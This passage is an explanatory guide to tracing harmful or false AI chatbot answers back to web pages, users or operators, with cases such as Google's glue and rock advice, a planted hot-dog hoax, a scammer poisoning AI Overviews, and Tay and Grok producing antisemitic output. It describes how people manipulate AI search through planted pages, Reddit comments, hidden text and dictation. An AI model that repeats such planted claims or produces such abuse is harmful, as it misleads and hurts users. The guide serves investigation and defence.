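# When an AI's alarming output came from a web page or a user: tracing the source before judging the model

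## Where the words in an AI answer come from

In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries recommended that people "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep cheese on a pizza. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to what looked like an eleven-year-old joke on the forum site Reddit. A Reddit user wrote the post, a search engine ranked it, a language model turned it into advice, and Google put the advice at the top of a results page.

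When a chatbot produces propaganda, satire or abuse, the trained model may have come up with the text itself, repeated text from its input, or written something new that the input prompted. The source determines what needs fixing and what people can learn about the model from the incident.

People use "the AI" to mean either the model or the system, but an investigator has to distinguish them. The model is the trained language model alone. The system is the whole product that a user uses, including the model, search, ranking, the developer's instructions and the filters. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Claude is the name of both, which adds to the confusion.

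### One question, step by step

*Web search tool*, Anthropic's manual page for developers who build on its Claude models, uses a question about the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, as its worked example. The question is mundane, which makes it easier to see how the tool works.

In current products, the model usually decides first whether to search the web. OpenAI lets its models decide based on the content of the prompt, although one of its older interfaces always searches first. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for news, prices and other things that change, and answers from "stable knowledge" for questions about established facts. A question about a birth date could be handled either way, so one run might use web pages and another only what the model learned in training.

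If the model does search, it writes a query, in this case "claude shannon birth date". Broader questions produce several queries at once, a technique Google calls "query fan-out" in its 2026 guide for website owners. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", neither of which the user typed. Someone who investigates a strange answer by pasting the user's question into a search box may therefore never see the page that influenced it.

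A search engine then ranks pages for each query. Google's AI features use its ordinary search ranking, and a page qualifies only if it is in the index and Search could show it with a snippet. That keeps out many bad pages, but if hardly anyone has written seriously about an odd question, a joke that answers it in the right words may be the most relevant page.

Next, passages from the pages enter the context, which is all the text that the system gives the model before it answers. Fetching outside text and placing it in the context is called retrieval. The amount of a page that gets through varies. OpenAI lets developers set the amount of search text that reaches the model to low, medium or high, and its reasoning models can also open a page and search within it. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs a small program that filters the results before they enter the context.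 Such trimming saves money, but it could also remove the line that marks a page as satire, or a reply warning people not to try what the page describes.

The model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token:

*p*(next token | context, answer so far; weights)

The model uses its weights, the numbers fixed by training, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token in line with those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation. The same process can produce a sentence copied from a web page or one learned in training, so the answer alone seldom shows where a sentence came from. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

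In Anthropic's example, the resulting sentence gives Shannon's birth as April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. A consumer product has more parts than this. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists safety filters, spam protections, and rules about which questions get an AI summary.

### What else is in the context

The user sees a question and an answer, while the model may have had thousands of words to go on. Besides web pages, the context can hold:

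- Instructions from the company that made the model and from the developer who built the product. As OpenAI acknowledges, these can conflict with each other and with what the user asks for.
- The user's own text, including anything the user pasted in or uploaded.
- Earlier turns of the conversation. If someone asks Google's AI Mode to compare cats and dogs and then asks which one lives longer, the second answer will still be about cats and dogs. Google concedes that material sometimes carries over between questions that the user meant to keep separate.
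- Memory, meaning notes that the system kept from past conversations. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour gained a subsection in October 2026 on how conversations and memories should inform a model's reading of what people want, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported.
- Results from other tools, such as a company database. Anthropic lets developers supply their own documents in the form of search results, and Claude then cites them just as it cites the web. A cited source need not have come from a web search at all.

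All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes how a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), becomes a single string with short markers where each message begins. OpenAI publishes a code library that does the same conversion for its gpt-oss models. In one of the Hugging Face guide's examples, a system message tells the model to talk like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the reply begins "Matey". Someone who saw only the question and the reply might wonder what had gone wrong with the model.

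Companies train their models to treat text differently depending on the markers around it, so that a developer's instruction counts for more than a sentence on a web page. This learned behavior can fail. Even basic turn-taking depends on it. Hugging Face warns that if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

### Knowledge in the weights and text in the context

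A model's weights store its knowledge and habits. They are the same for everyone who uses that version of the model, and they do not change during a conversation. The context differs in each conversation and does not affect anyone else's.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how much training and web search each contribute to an answer. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from each day's BBC News, so the questions were about reports newer than the models' training data. In a comparison of the same systems, accuracy was 89–97% with search on and 51–61% with it off.

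The lower figure comes from models that had no access to the news. They still answered more than half of the questions correctly, while guessing among the five options would have scored 20%. Presumably, they could rule out some options using the wording and their background knowledge of the people and places involved. A model with search turned off can therefore answer some questions correctly even about events it was never trained on.

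The two sources overlap for older material. A joke that has been on Reddit for eleven years may well have been in the training text too, so the same words were available from both places. Finding a matching web page therefore does not always establish a claim's provenance, which is where its content came from.

### Copied, triggered and unprompted output

Copied output takes its content from the context, either word for word or in paraphrase. For example, someone might ask about their town's water supply, and the search might return a satirical local site where the mayor has replaced the tap water with lemonade. If the answer reports the switch, the whole claim came from the page. A system can also copy a falsehood from the user's message. When Suzgun and colleagues put false premises in their questions, the most susceptible chatbot accepted the invented facts 64% of the time.

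The content of triggered output comes from the model's weights, but the output appears only when certain text is in the context. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page about a housing dispute between two ethnic groups. The page is heated in tone but contains no slurs, yet the summary contains one. When the user repeatedly asks about the same dispute without the page, the slur never appears. Experiments in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) give reason to worry about this effect, since models gave more harmful answers to harmful requests when the text of a retrieved page was in the context.

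Unprompted output appears at a similar rate with or without the suspected text. For example, a model asked for a lentil soup recipe might insult vegetarians in 4 runs out of 100 with a certain food blog in the context and in 5 out of 100 without it, so the blog is not the cause. "Unprompted" is a slightly loose word here and means only that the suspected text made no difference. There is always a prompt of some sort, and another part of the context might still be responsible.

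The soup example also shows why the definition uses rates. If an investigator removed the blog, asked once more and got a polite recipe, they would learn almost nothing, because 95 runs in 100 are polite anyway.

One answer can mix the three kinds, with a copied figure in one sentence and a triggered insult in the next. The labels therefore apply to individual claims and phrases.

An answer can attribute a copied claim to its source or assert it in the system's own voice. "A satirical website reports that the mayor has switched the town to lemonade" is attributed, while "Your tap water is now lemonade" is asserted. Both sentences copy the same page, but the first could leave a reader correctly informed. Adding a link after the second would not make it attributed, because the wording would still commit the system to the claim. Systems can also attribute a claim to a page that doesn't contain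 it, which makes an investigator's work harder because triggered output then looks like copied output until someone reads the page.

### Dispositions, and faults of the model or the system

A disposition is a model's tendency to produce a kind of output under stated conditions. A model can have a disposition even when those conditions are absent, just as dry sugar still has a disposition to dissolve in water. Stating the conditions makes a claim about a disposition testable. "This model is hateful" is too vague to test, but we can test the claim that a model asked to summarize a forum thread containing slurs will repeat them in its own voice in 30 runs out of 100.

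Tracing bad advice to a web page does not clear the model. The problem is then a tendency to repeat bad advice already in the context, rather than a tendency to invent it. The difference may matter little to someone who followed advice to put glue in their pizza sauce, but the two tendencies need different fixes.

Some of those repairs have nothing to do with the model. A rough way to divide the blame is to ask what a careful reader could have made of the text in the context. If the only relevant passage was a deadpan joke with the name of the forum cut off, the fault lies mainly with the rest of the system. The model is at fault if the passage was plainly labeled as satire and the answer asserted it anyway. After the glue episode, Google chose to work on the system. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company blog post from May 2024, gives a sample of the fixes, which includes limits on satire and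 user-generated content as sources and tighter rules about which queries get a summary, but not retraining the model.

Suzgun and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary factual errors. They tested whole systems, including search, and over 70% of the mistakes occurred because the system retrieved the wrong page or no useful page. When a system found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer.

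The split between the model and its search tool is less clean than it looks, because the model writes the queries and, in the newest tools, also writes the code that discards some of the results. A badly chosen query is the model's fault, but in the logs it will look like a search failure.

### What a citation shows

Google's documentation for developers who connect its Gemini models to search describes a citation as an annotation that ties part of the answer to a web address. The company's guide for website owners describes the linked pages as ones that "support the information in the response". A page can support a sentence that the model would have written anyway, so a link after a sentence does not necessarily show where the sentence came from.

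The Shannon example illustrates the gap. The answer gives a date and a birthplace, Petoskey, and cites one passage from Wikipedia. As Anthropic prints it, that passage gives the date but breaks off partway through a list of Shannon's professions, before any mention of Petoskey. The birthplace may have come from further down the same page or from the model's weights, which very likely also contain the birthplace of someone so famous, and the citation doesn't show which.

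Some links may point to pages that played no part in the wording. When Google introduced AI Mode in 2025, it said its models could find more supporting pages while a response was being written, so the product could display a wider set of links next to it. A page that shaped the answer can also go unlinked. OpenAI's inline citations cover only the most relevant references, and developers have to request a separate field for the complete, often longer, list of addresses the model consulted.

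A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the statement. Suzgun and colleagues point to earlier work on medical answers in which the sources may not have adequately supported 30–50% of individual statements. To find out whether an answer depended on a page, someone has to remove or change the page in the context and ask again.

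## Confirming the output and finding the text behind it

The investigator first establishes that the output occurred, then looks for the text it most likely came from. Both steps come before removing a page from the context and asking again, because that test is wasted effort if the reported answer never appeared or the investigator removes the wrong page.

### Faked screenshots and answers that disappear

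Reports of a shocking AI answer often come as a screenshot, which is weak evidence. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the text on a page and then screenshot it. Checking for signs of image editing won't reveal this, because the image itself is unedited.

In May 2024, people were sharing strange examples of AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. Google said these included "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some were silly, but others appeared to show dangerous answers about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Google said the dangerous ones "never appeared" in its search results.

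This is Google's own account, and it had an obvious interest in the matter. Google presumably has better records than anyone of what its product displayed, but its post included none of them. *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don't.)*, an article in Popular Science, quotes a slightly earlier and vaguer statement, from May 28, in which Google mentioned "examples that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Unlike the doctored examples, those that Google couldn't reproduce may well have been real, and Popular Science had no way to tell which were which. One of the magazine's examples was an overview claiming that President John Adams graduated from the University of Wisconsin 21 times.

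Google encouraged people who came across these screenshots to run the search themselves. This is good advice, since getting the same answer shows that the system can produce it, but the answer may fail to reappear for several reasons other than the screenshot being fake.

An output that no longer appears may still have been real, because the company may have fixed the problem. While the story was still news, Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* noted that Google was "no longer pushing a rock diet", though that answer had been real. Companies still react this way. In January 2026, Google withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches after the Guardian reported that they contained inaccurate health information.

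Reruns can also fail to reproduce an answer by chance. If a system gives a certain answer in 5% of runs, the probability that 20 reruns all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and it takes about 60 reruns to bring that probability below 5%. These figures assume that the system and the web haven't changed since the original answer.

Wording matters too, because many searches produce no AI Overview. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who checks a screenshot by typing a few keywords could easily see no overview, even though the original question still produces one. The researchers ran all their searches from Northern Virginia and limited their conclusions to the United States, since the answers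 may also vary by place.

A failed search therefore can't prove that an output never appeared. Even when a search succeeds, the answer may now come from a different page, such as a news report about the original answer, though this is a smaller weakness.

### What to save

Xu and colleagues' crawler is a good example of how to collect evidence. It opened a fresh browser for every query, with no cookies or history, so that earlier searches couldn't influence the result. When an overview appeared, it clicked "Show more" to get the full text, because Google shortens long overviews by default. It then stored the overview, its citations, the ordinary results on the same page and the content of every cited page.

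One person can do much the same by hand. The useful things to get, from the person reporting the output or from a fresh run, are:

- The whole conversation, and not only the alarming turn. A share link, if the product offers one, is better than an image because the copy sits on the company's own site. The link may leave out memory and hidden instructions, and its owner may delete it, so it is worth saving what it shows.
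- The exact question, including any misspellings.
- The date, time and time zone, plus the country and language.
- The product, the model version and the settings, above all whether search was on. "Gemini" could mean an app, the model behind Google's AI Overviews or some other company's product built on it.
- The search queries that the model wrote, if the product or the developer's logs show them.
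- Every cited address, and the longer list of pages consulted where a developer can get it.
- A copy of each of those pages.

Saving copies is urgent because website owners edit pages and forum users delete comments. A public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine provides a dated copy that other people can check. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) linked to an archived copy of a dubious company website instead of relying on the live one.

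It is best to save the page's underlying code as well as a screenshot, because hidden text would appear only in the code. According to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, Google bans hiding white text on a page and showing search engines different content from what visitors see, among other tricks. If the site served the search engine a different page, an ordinary visitor's copy won't contain the relevant words, and only the system's own logs could show what the model received.

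### Searching for the source

The search for the source can start with the pages that the answer cites, but it often has to go further. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited text and another 7.0% did not appear in the text that their program could retrieve, though some of that 7.0% may have been on parts of pages that the program missed. Checking the ordinary search results isn't enough either, because 29.8% of the websites that the overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query.

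If the citations lead nowhere, the investigator can search for details from the answer, preferably rare ones. Elliott, a reporter at ProPublica, was checking the website of an oil storage firm that a Texas businessman had incorporated. The site listed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of storage, which didn't fit what Elliott and colleagues had learned about the businessman. Searches for its chief executive, "Sarah Jenkins", and chief technology officer, "David Chen", found neither, but searches for such common names prove little, so Elliott tried a more unusual name. The phone numbers did more to show that the website was fictitious, because they belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an OB-GYN office.

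The same approach works on an AI answer. An odd quantity, an invented name or a strange phrase is worth searching for in quotation marks. Leaving the AI product's name out of the search helps keep the results from filling up with articles about the answer.

A candidate page has to be older than the output. The date shown on a page is often that of its latest edit, and a page that copied the AI's answer can look exactly like the answer's source. An archived copy from before the output is the best proof that the page came first. Even then, the system may not have been able to reach the page, for example if the search engine had not yet indexed it.

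The last step is to compare the wording. How much a shared detail counts for depends on how likely the answer was to contain it anyway:

*p*(detail in answer | answer drew on the page) / *p*(detail in answer | answer did not)

The higher this ratio, the stronger the evidence. Claude Shannon's birth date is on many pages and almost certainly in the model's weights, so the top and bottom are both close to 1, and a match with any one page is almost no evidence that the date came from there. For a made-up detail that exists on only one page, the bottom is close to zero. Shared errors are useful evidence because many people can get the same fact right independently, but they seldom invent the same mistake. Mapmakers have long used this principle, adding fictitious streets to their maps to catch anyone who copied them.

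A close match shows that the words share an origin. Whether they came through search or training is a matter for reruns without search.

### The advice to eat rocks

The rocks answer matches its source text very closely. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, recorded the full answer on May 23, 2024. In response to the question "how many rocks should i eat", the overview recommended at least one a day (Gruber, 2024).

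The source was a satirical article from the Onion, which ran it in 2021. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, put an excerpt on its own site the same year. The excerpt is still online as ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), and the phrases line up closely:

| AI Overview, as Gruber recorded it | ResFrac's copy of the Onion article |
|---|---|
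| "UC Berkeley geologists" | "Geologists at UC Berkeley" |
| "at least one small rock per day" | "at least one small rock per day" |
| "minerals and vitamins that are important for digestive health" | "vitamins and minerals critical to digestive health" |
| pebbles "can get stuck in the large intestine" | no equivalent |

The seven identical words are good evidence of the source, but the attribution to Berkeley geologists is better evidence. Someone could conceivably come up with one small rock a day independently, but it is very hard to see why they would also credit the idea to Berkeley.

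In the final row, the overview added that some people consider regular pebble-eating a bad idea, but the warning in ResFrac's excerpt is about "overzealous Americans" who tried to eat boulders. The sensible caution came from somewhere else, possibly another page or the model's weights.

The Onion's page and ResFrac's have the same text, so the wording can't show which one the system used, but the citation helps. Google said the overview linked to a geological software provider's website, and ResFrac reported that people had seen its name among the sources. The difference matters because a geological software company looks like a respectable authority on rocks, while the Onion is famous for satire. ResFrac had posted the article because the geophysicist in the Onion's photo was one of its advisers.

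ResFrac's page also shows why dated copies matter. In May 2024 the company added a note that welcomes "our AI visitors" and thanks the Onion for the content. Nothing else in the page's text names the Onion. An investigator who saved the page today might conclude that the system had ignored a clear label, but the company added that label in response to the system's answer.

Another overview about eating rocks matched the Onion article less closely. It said "the right rocks" were good for people because they contain minerals important for health. Roytburg (2024), a Fortune reporter, quoted it in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* and wrote that it was "apparently" based on the Onion. Roytburg was right to hedge, since the overview mentions neither Berkeley nor a daily dose, and the wording alone makes the link only plausible.

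Some matches are even shorter. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reported that an overview gave "black" as the color of highlighter the CIA uses, an Onion joke from 2005. One word is normally far too little to identify a source, and it is some evidence here only because black is such an odd color for a highlighter.

### Data voids

Google said the rocks answer came from a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that poor material dominates the results. One of the few pages about how many rocks to eat was a joke.

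Google supported this by pointing out that practically nobody had searched for the question before the screenshots spread, as anyone could check on Google Trends, its public search-tracking tool. This is slightly different from showing a data void, which depends on how many people have answered the question well. Questions that few people search for tend to have few good answers, because writers and businesses produce pages on topics that people search for, but an investigator should check both. To check for good answers, the investigator can run the query in an ordinary search engine and count how many results deal with the question seriously.

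The data void explanation doesn't fit the glue advice nearly as well. Plenty of people have written about keeping cheese on a pizza, and Platformer classed it among the straightforward questions that the older version of Google handled "just fine". Google didn't call that case a data void. It attributed the advice to forums, which it said are often a great source of first-hand information but sometimes offer "less-than-helpful advice".

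The company's fixes followed this division. It improved detection of nonsensical queries and limited satire to deal with questions like the one about rocks, and it limited user-written content to deal with the glue problem. It reported more than a dozen technical changes in all, and said it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or similar content, so it doesn't measure how often the overviews repeated jokes.

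### The glue advice

The glue joke came from a Reddit user called Fucksmith, whose comment recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue into the sauce for a little extra tackiness. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* quotes the overview as recommending "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" in the sauce "to give it more tackiness". The matching quantity is the best clue that the overview drew on the comment, since someone making up glue advice could have picked a spoonful or a squirt. "Tackiness" is also an unusual word in a recipe.

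The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quotes Fucksmith's further remark that the glue will "add a little unique flavor". The overview's glue sentence also omits this remark, which is the line most likely to tell a reader that the comment is a joke. The glue was only one of several suggestions in the overview, and the rest resembled normal cooking advice, such as the suggestion in Gruber's record to mix cheese into the sauce.

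Retellings of the overview vary, so it is better to work from the original text. Popular Science reported "1/8 cup of Elmer's glue". Two years later, in the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain recalled a quarter of a cup of Elmer's in the cheese. The brand name is in the Reddit comment but not in the overview as 404 Media and the Daily Dot quoted it. There may have been more than one version of the overview, but it is at least as likely that people who had read both the overview and the comment mixed them up. An investigator working from one of these retellings could match "Elmer's" to the Reddit comment even though a journalist had added the name.

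### When the news becomes the source

A few weeks later, developer Colin McMillen noticed that a search for "how much glue to add to pizza" still produced an overview with a recommended amount. 9to5Google reported that the overview now drew on news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result, and Roytburg identified one of the cited articles as a Business Insider piece about the incident.

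A Reddit comment led to an AI Overview in May, which led to news reports, which led to a second AI Overview in June. Someone who began investigating in June would have found Business Insider in the citations and a very close match in the wording. Business Insider would be the correct source for the June answer, but it could not have been the source for the May one because the article didn't exist yet. Comparing dates is the only simple way to tell which text was behind each answer.

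Circular sourcing also makes a claim look better supported than it is. By June, a search for pizza glue would have turned up many articles repeating the same eighth of a cup, all based on one joke. Ten pages that copied each other count as one source. A shared quantity or misquotation can reveal the copying, just as it can link an answer to a page.

The June answer is arguably a worse failure than the May one. Fucksmith's comment was deadpan, but the news reports were about how ridiculous the advice was. 9to5Google concluded that AI Overviews would use information even when the context made clear that it was wrong. The full articles did make that clear, but the model may have received only a short passage containing the quantity, without the mockery around it. The June question also assumed that some amount of glue was appropriate, unlike the original pizza question.

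The overview was gone when 9to5Google tried the search, a day after The Verge confirmed it. Reporters at Fortune couldn't get one either. If McMillen and The Verge hadn't recorded the answer, the company could have truthfully said that nobody could reproduce it.

### A hoax with a known origin

In all these cases people started with an answer and worked backwards to its source. In February 2026 Germain went the other way, planting a false claim on the web and waiting to see where it would appear.

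Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It claimed that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a nonexistent 2026 championship in South Dakota. Germain put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* found that the Google Trends line for the topic was flat, so there was probably little competition from other pages.

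Within 24 hours, Google's systems and ChatGPT were repeating the claims to people who asked. Gemini repeated them almost word for word in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat them.

The matching text is much stronger evidence of the source here than in the rocks or glue cases. The contest was fictional and new, so a model could not have learned about it in training, and at first no other page could have supplied it. The speed with which the output appeared also suggests that it didn't come from training, since companies don't retrain and release their models overnight. The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless discussed the hoax under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

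Claude's result is harder to interpret. Gizmodo wrote that it was "either more discerning or didn't catch on as quickly". Claude may have found the page and rejected it, its search tool may not have returned the page, or it may have answered without searching. Only the first would be evidence of better judgment. The search queries and the list of retrieved pages would show which of these happened, which is another reason to save them.

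The systems that repeated the story sometimes added that it might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire" to the article, which seemed to work, Futurism reported. This suggests that the systems were accepting the page's description of itself. But it was not a controlled test, because Germain made the change on a live website and search rankings could also have shifted over the same period.

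The answers changed after the BBC published Germain's report and other outlets picked it up. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the overview read "there are no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". In response to further questions, it mentioned a "misinformation case" involving an unnamed journalist, with no link to Germain's page or to the BBC. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking led by the journalist Kara Swisher. When Gizmodo asked for real information instead, ChatGPT named Germain, traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to the original post. On February 25 a commenter on Schneier's blog posted a reply from the chatbot Grok that also treated the championship as made up.

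Gizmodo guessed that the companies had updated their systems, and they may have. A simpler possibility is that the search results now included articles explaining the hoax. ChatGPT linked to several of those articles, and the overview mentioned a "recent study" of AI systems falling for fabricated blog posts, so at least some of the coverage had probably reached the models' context.

A second hoax by Germain, an invented ranking of traffic cops who were good at hula-hooping, supports this reading a little. During the Scientific American interview, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for it and got an AI Overview that presented the officers as real, including Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops. If Google had by then made a general fix for this kind of page, it didn't work on this one. But a fix aimed only at the hot dog hoax would explain the difference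 as well as the press coverage does.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article saying she had won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot continued to name Germain as champion. Germain suspected that his claim had more weight in search because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC had done so to explain that it was false. Her attempt shows that a matching page on the web is not enough, because the system also has to retrieve it and give it more weight than other pages.

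Planted claims work as tracers only for a short time, because once other sites repeat the story, a match no longer identifies the original page. Each one also adds a little more rubbish to the web. Companies use methods like Germain's, and some may have done so before him. He cited a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best" questions cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. When an answer recommends a company, its website is therefore a sensible place to look for the source.

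### The false 49er

A 2026 criminal case involves a similar kind of false claim outside an experiment. Federal prosecutors charged Daejon Love and Taylor Chan with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. Love often posed as a San Francisco 49ers player, according to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026). These are accusations, and the law presumes both men innocent.

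Some of the women grew suspicious and looked Love up. *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) quotes an affidavit in which an FBI agent wrote that, because of Love's false social media posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". The posts included training videos in 49ers gear and a TikTok video with nearly 100,000 views.

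*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a screenshot Love shared on Instagram, in which an AI Overview called him a wide receiver for the 49ers. The screenshot alone would be poor evidence, especially since prosecutors accuse Love of faking bank balances on a phone. But in January 2026, FBI investigators typed his name into search engines themselves and found that the results sometimes described him as a 49er. The word "sometimes" is useful because it suggests that they searched more than once and recorded when the description did not appear.

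The evidence that the claim came from Love's own accounts is mainly by elimination. He wasn't a 49er, so there was no reason for a reliable page to say he was, and he repeatedly said so on his accounts. The complaint includes a picture of the search results for "daejon love 49ers", in which the team's official roster appears between links to his profiles. The roster could have exposed the lie, but only to a reader who noticed that his name was missing. There was probably no page stating that he doesn't play for the 49ers, because most false claims about obscure people have no page refuting them.

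### How AI Overviews handle satire now

Google's 2024 changes reduced the problem but didn't end it. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports that in April 2025 Ben Black, who runs a community news site in Wales, found an AI Overview presenting one of his old April Fools' stories as fact. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* says the story claimed that Guinness World Records had recognized the town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometer. Black had published it in 2020. Like the rocks article, the joke cited an authority, gave a precise-sounding finding and covered a subject that few other people had written about.

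The hot dog and hula-hoop hoaxes succeeded in early 2026. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research which found that a single planted Reddit comment could affect the answers to a whole cluster of related questions, and that 13 words of retrieved text could be enough. The researchers tested spam and scams rather than satire, but a joke in a forum comment could affect answers in the same way.

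Xu and colleagues reported a more favorable result, finding that the websites cited in AI Overviews were on average more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. However, their queries came from Google's list of trending searches and so were popular almost by definition, whereas jokes cause the most trouble on questions that almost nobody asks.

On May 15, 2026, Google revised its spam policy to name attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this clarified existing rules without adding new ones. The policy could apply to a company that plants a fake ranking of its own products. It has little bearing on Black's story about roundabouts, since he wrote it to amuse people in Cwmbran and wasn't trying to manipulate Google.

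## Checking for text supplied by users, threads and operators

The alarming words in an answer may have come from a person in the conversation instead of a web page. If a shopkeeper receives a threatening letter in a foreign language and asks a chatbot to translate it, the reply will contain a threat. In a screenshot that shows only the reply, the chatbot appears to be threatening someone, and an investigator could spend hours searching the web for text that was in the shopkeeper's message.

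### What to ask for and what to rerun

People supply text in several ways, and each leaves its own record. The operator in the last row of the table is whoever configured the product or bot, whether a large company or one hobbyist.

| What the person supplied | Record that reveals it | Rerun that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence to repeat (dictation) | The message just before the reply | Dictate a harmless, absurd sentence, then ask about the original topic without dictating anything |
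| A pasted or uploaded document | The whole conversation, with the attached files | Ask the same question without the document |
| A quotation to translate or summarize | The original text, side by side with the output | Give the model a mild text on the same subject and see whether it adds anything harsh |
| A leading premise | The exact question and the turns before it | Ask in neutral words |
| Role-play instructions | The start of the conversation, plus saved preferences and memory | Ask the last question again without the role |
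| Posts in a thread that the bot is answering | The chain of posts above the reply, including deleted ones | Ask the question on its own, then under a bland thread |
| A persona file or other operator instructions | The file itself and its edit history | Swap in a plain persona and keep everything else the same |

A leading premise may explain only part of an answer. The Intercept reported that in July 2025 someone asked xAI's model Grok 4 to say in one word which group was "primarily responsible" for mass migration to the West, and it answered "Jews." The question assumes that some group is to blame, and the one-word limit leaves no room to object. But the question doesn't name a group, so the user didn't supply the worst part of the answer.

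Role-play instructions are easy to miss because they may be dozens of messages above the reply. For example, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, a user who asks the model to play a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the usual guideline against swearing. A screenshot of the swearing would show a model doing what the user wanted.

Even a full transcript can mislead in two ways. When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT drops part of it, so the transcript may include text that the model could no longer see when it answered. And developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can send messages labeled "assistant" that no model wrote. If a transcript comes from a developer's software, the investigator should ask for the raw responses from OpenAI's servers.

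### Tay and "repeat after me"

In March 2016, Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it was meant to learn from the people it talked to. Within a day it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started the offensive conversations. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for the tweets.

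Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets by telling it to "repeat after me". One article archived in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, describes a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets. It found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had said, but some of the stranger ones were not.

No one seems to have published a count of the tweets that users dictated to Tay. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) shows that counting them was hard even on the day. The blogger first thought that Tay had stored users' text and reused it later, but withdrew this after finding no examples. Tay seemed to repeat text only straight after the command, and trolls then spread screenshots of the result. About an hour later, the blogger added that Business Insider had attributed "some — but not all" of the offensive comments to the command. Business Insider's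 pictures suggested that other offensive tweets had no command before them, but the pictures appeared to come from the trolls' own posts, so someone may have cropped the command out.

The accounts also disagree about what "repeat after me" was. One article in the AI Incident Database calls it a function Microsoft built into Tay, while another entry notes that the public doesn't know whether it was built in or learned. The dictated tweets show a badly chosen feature if Microsoft programmed the command, but something about how the model learned if Tay picked it up from conversations. According to a further report in the database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability. A 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with abuse is outside evidence of coordination, but Microsoft is the only source on the nature of the vulnerability.

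### Grok's replies on X in July 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a post and get a public reply. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

The best-known thread began with a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a girl reacts to a sexist comment about women in the military. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* recounts that another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". "Every damn time" is an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames.

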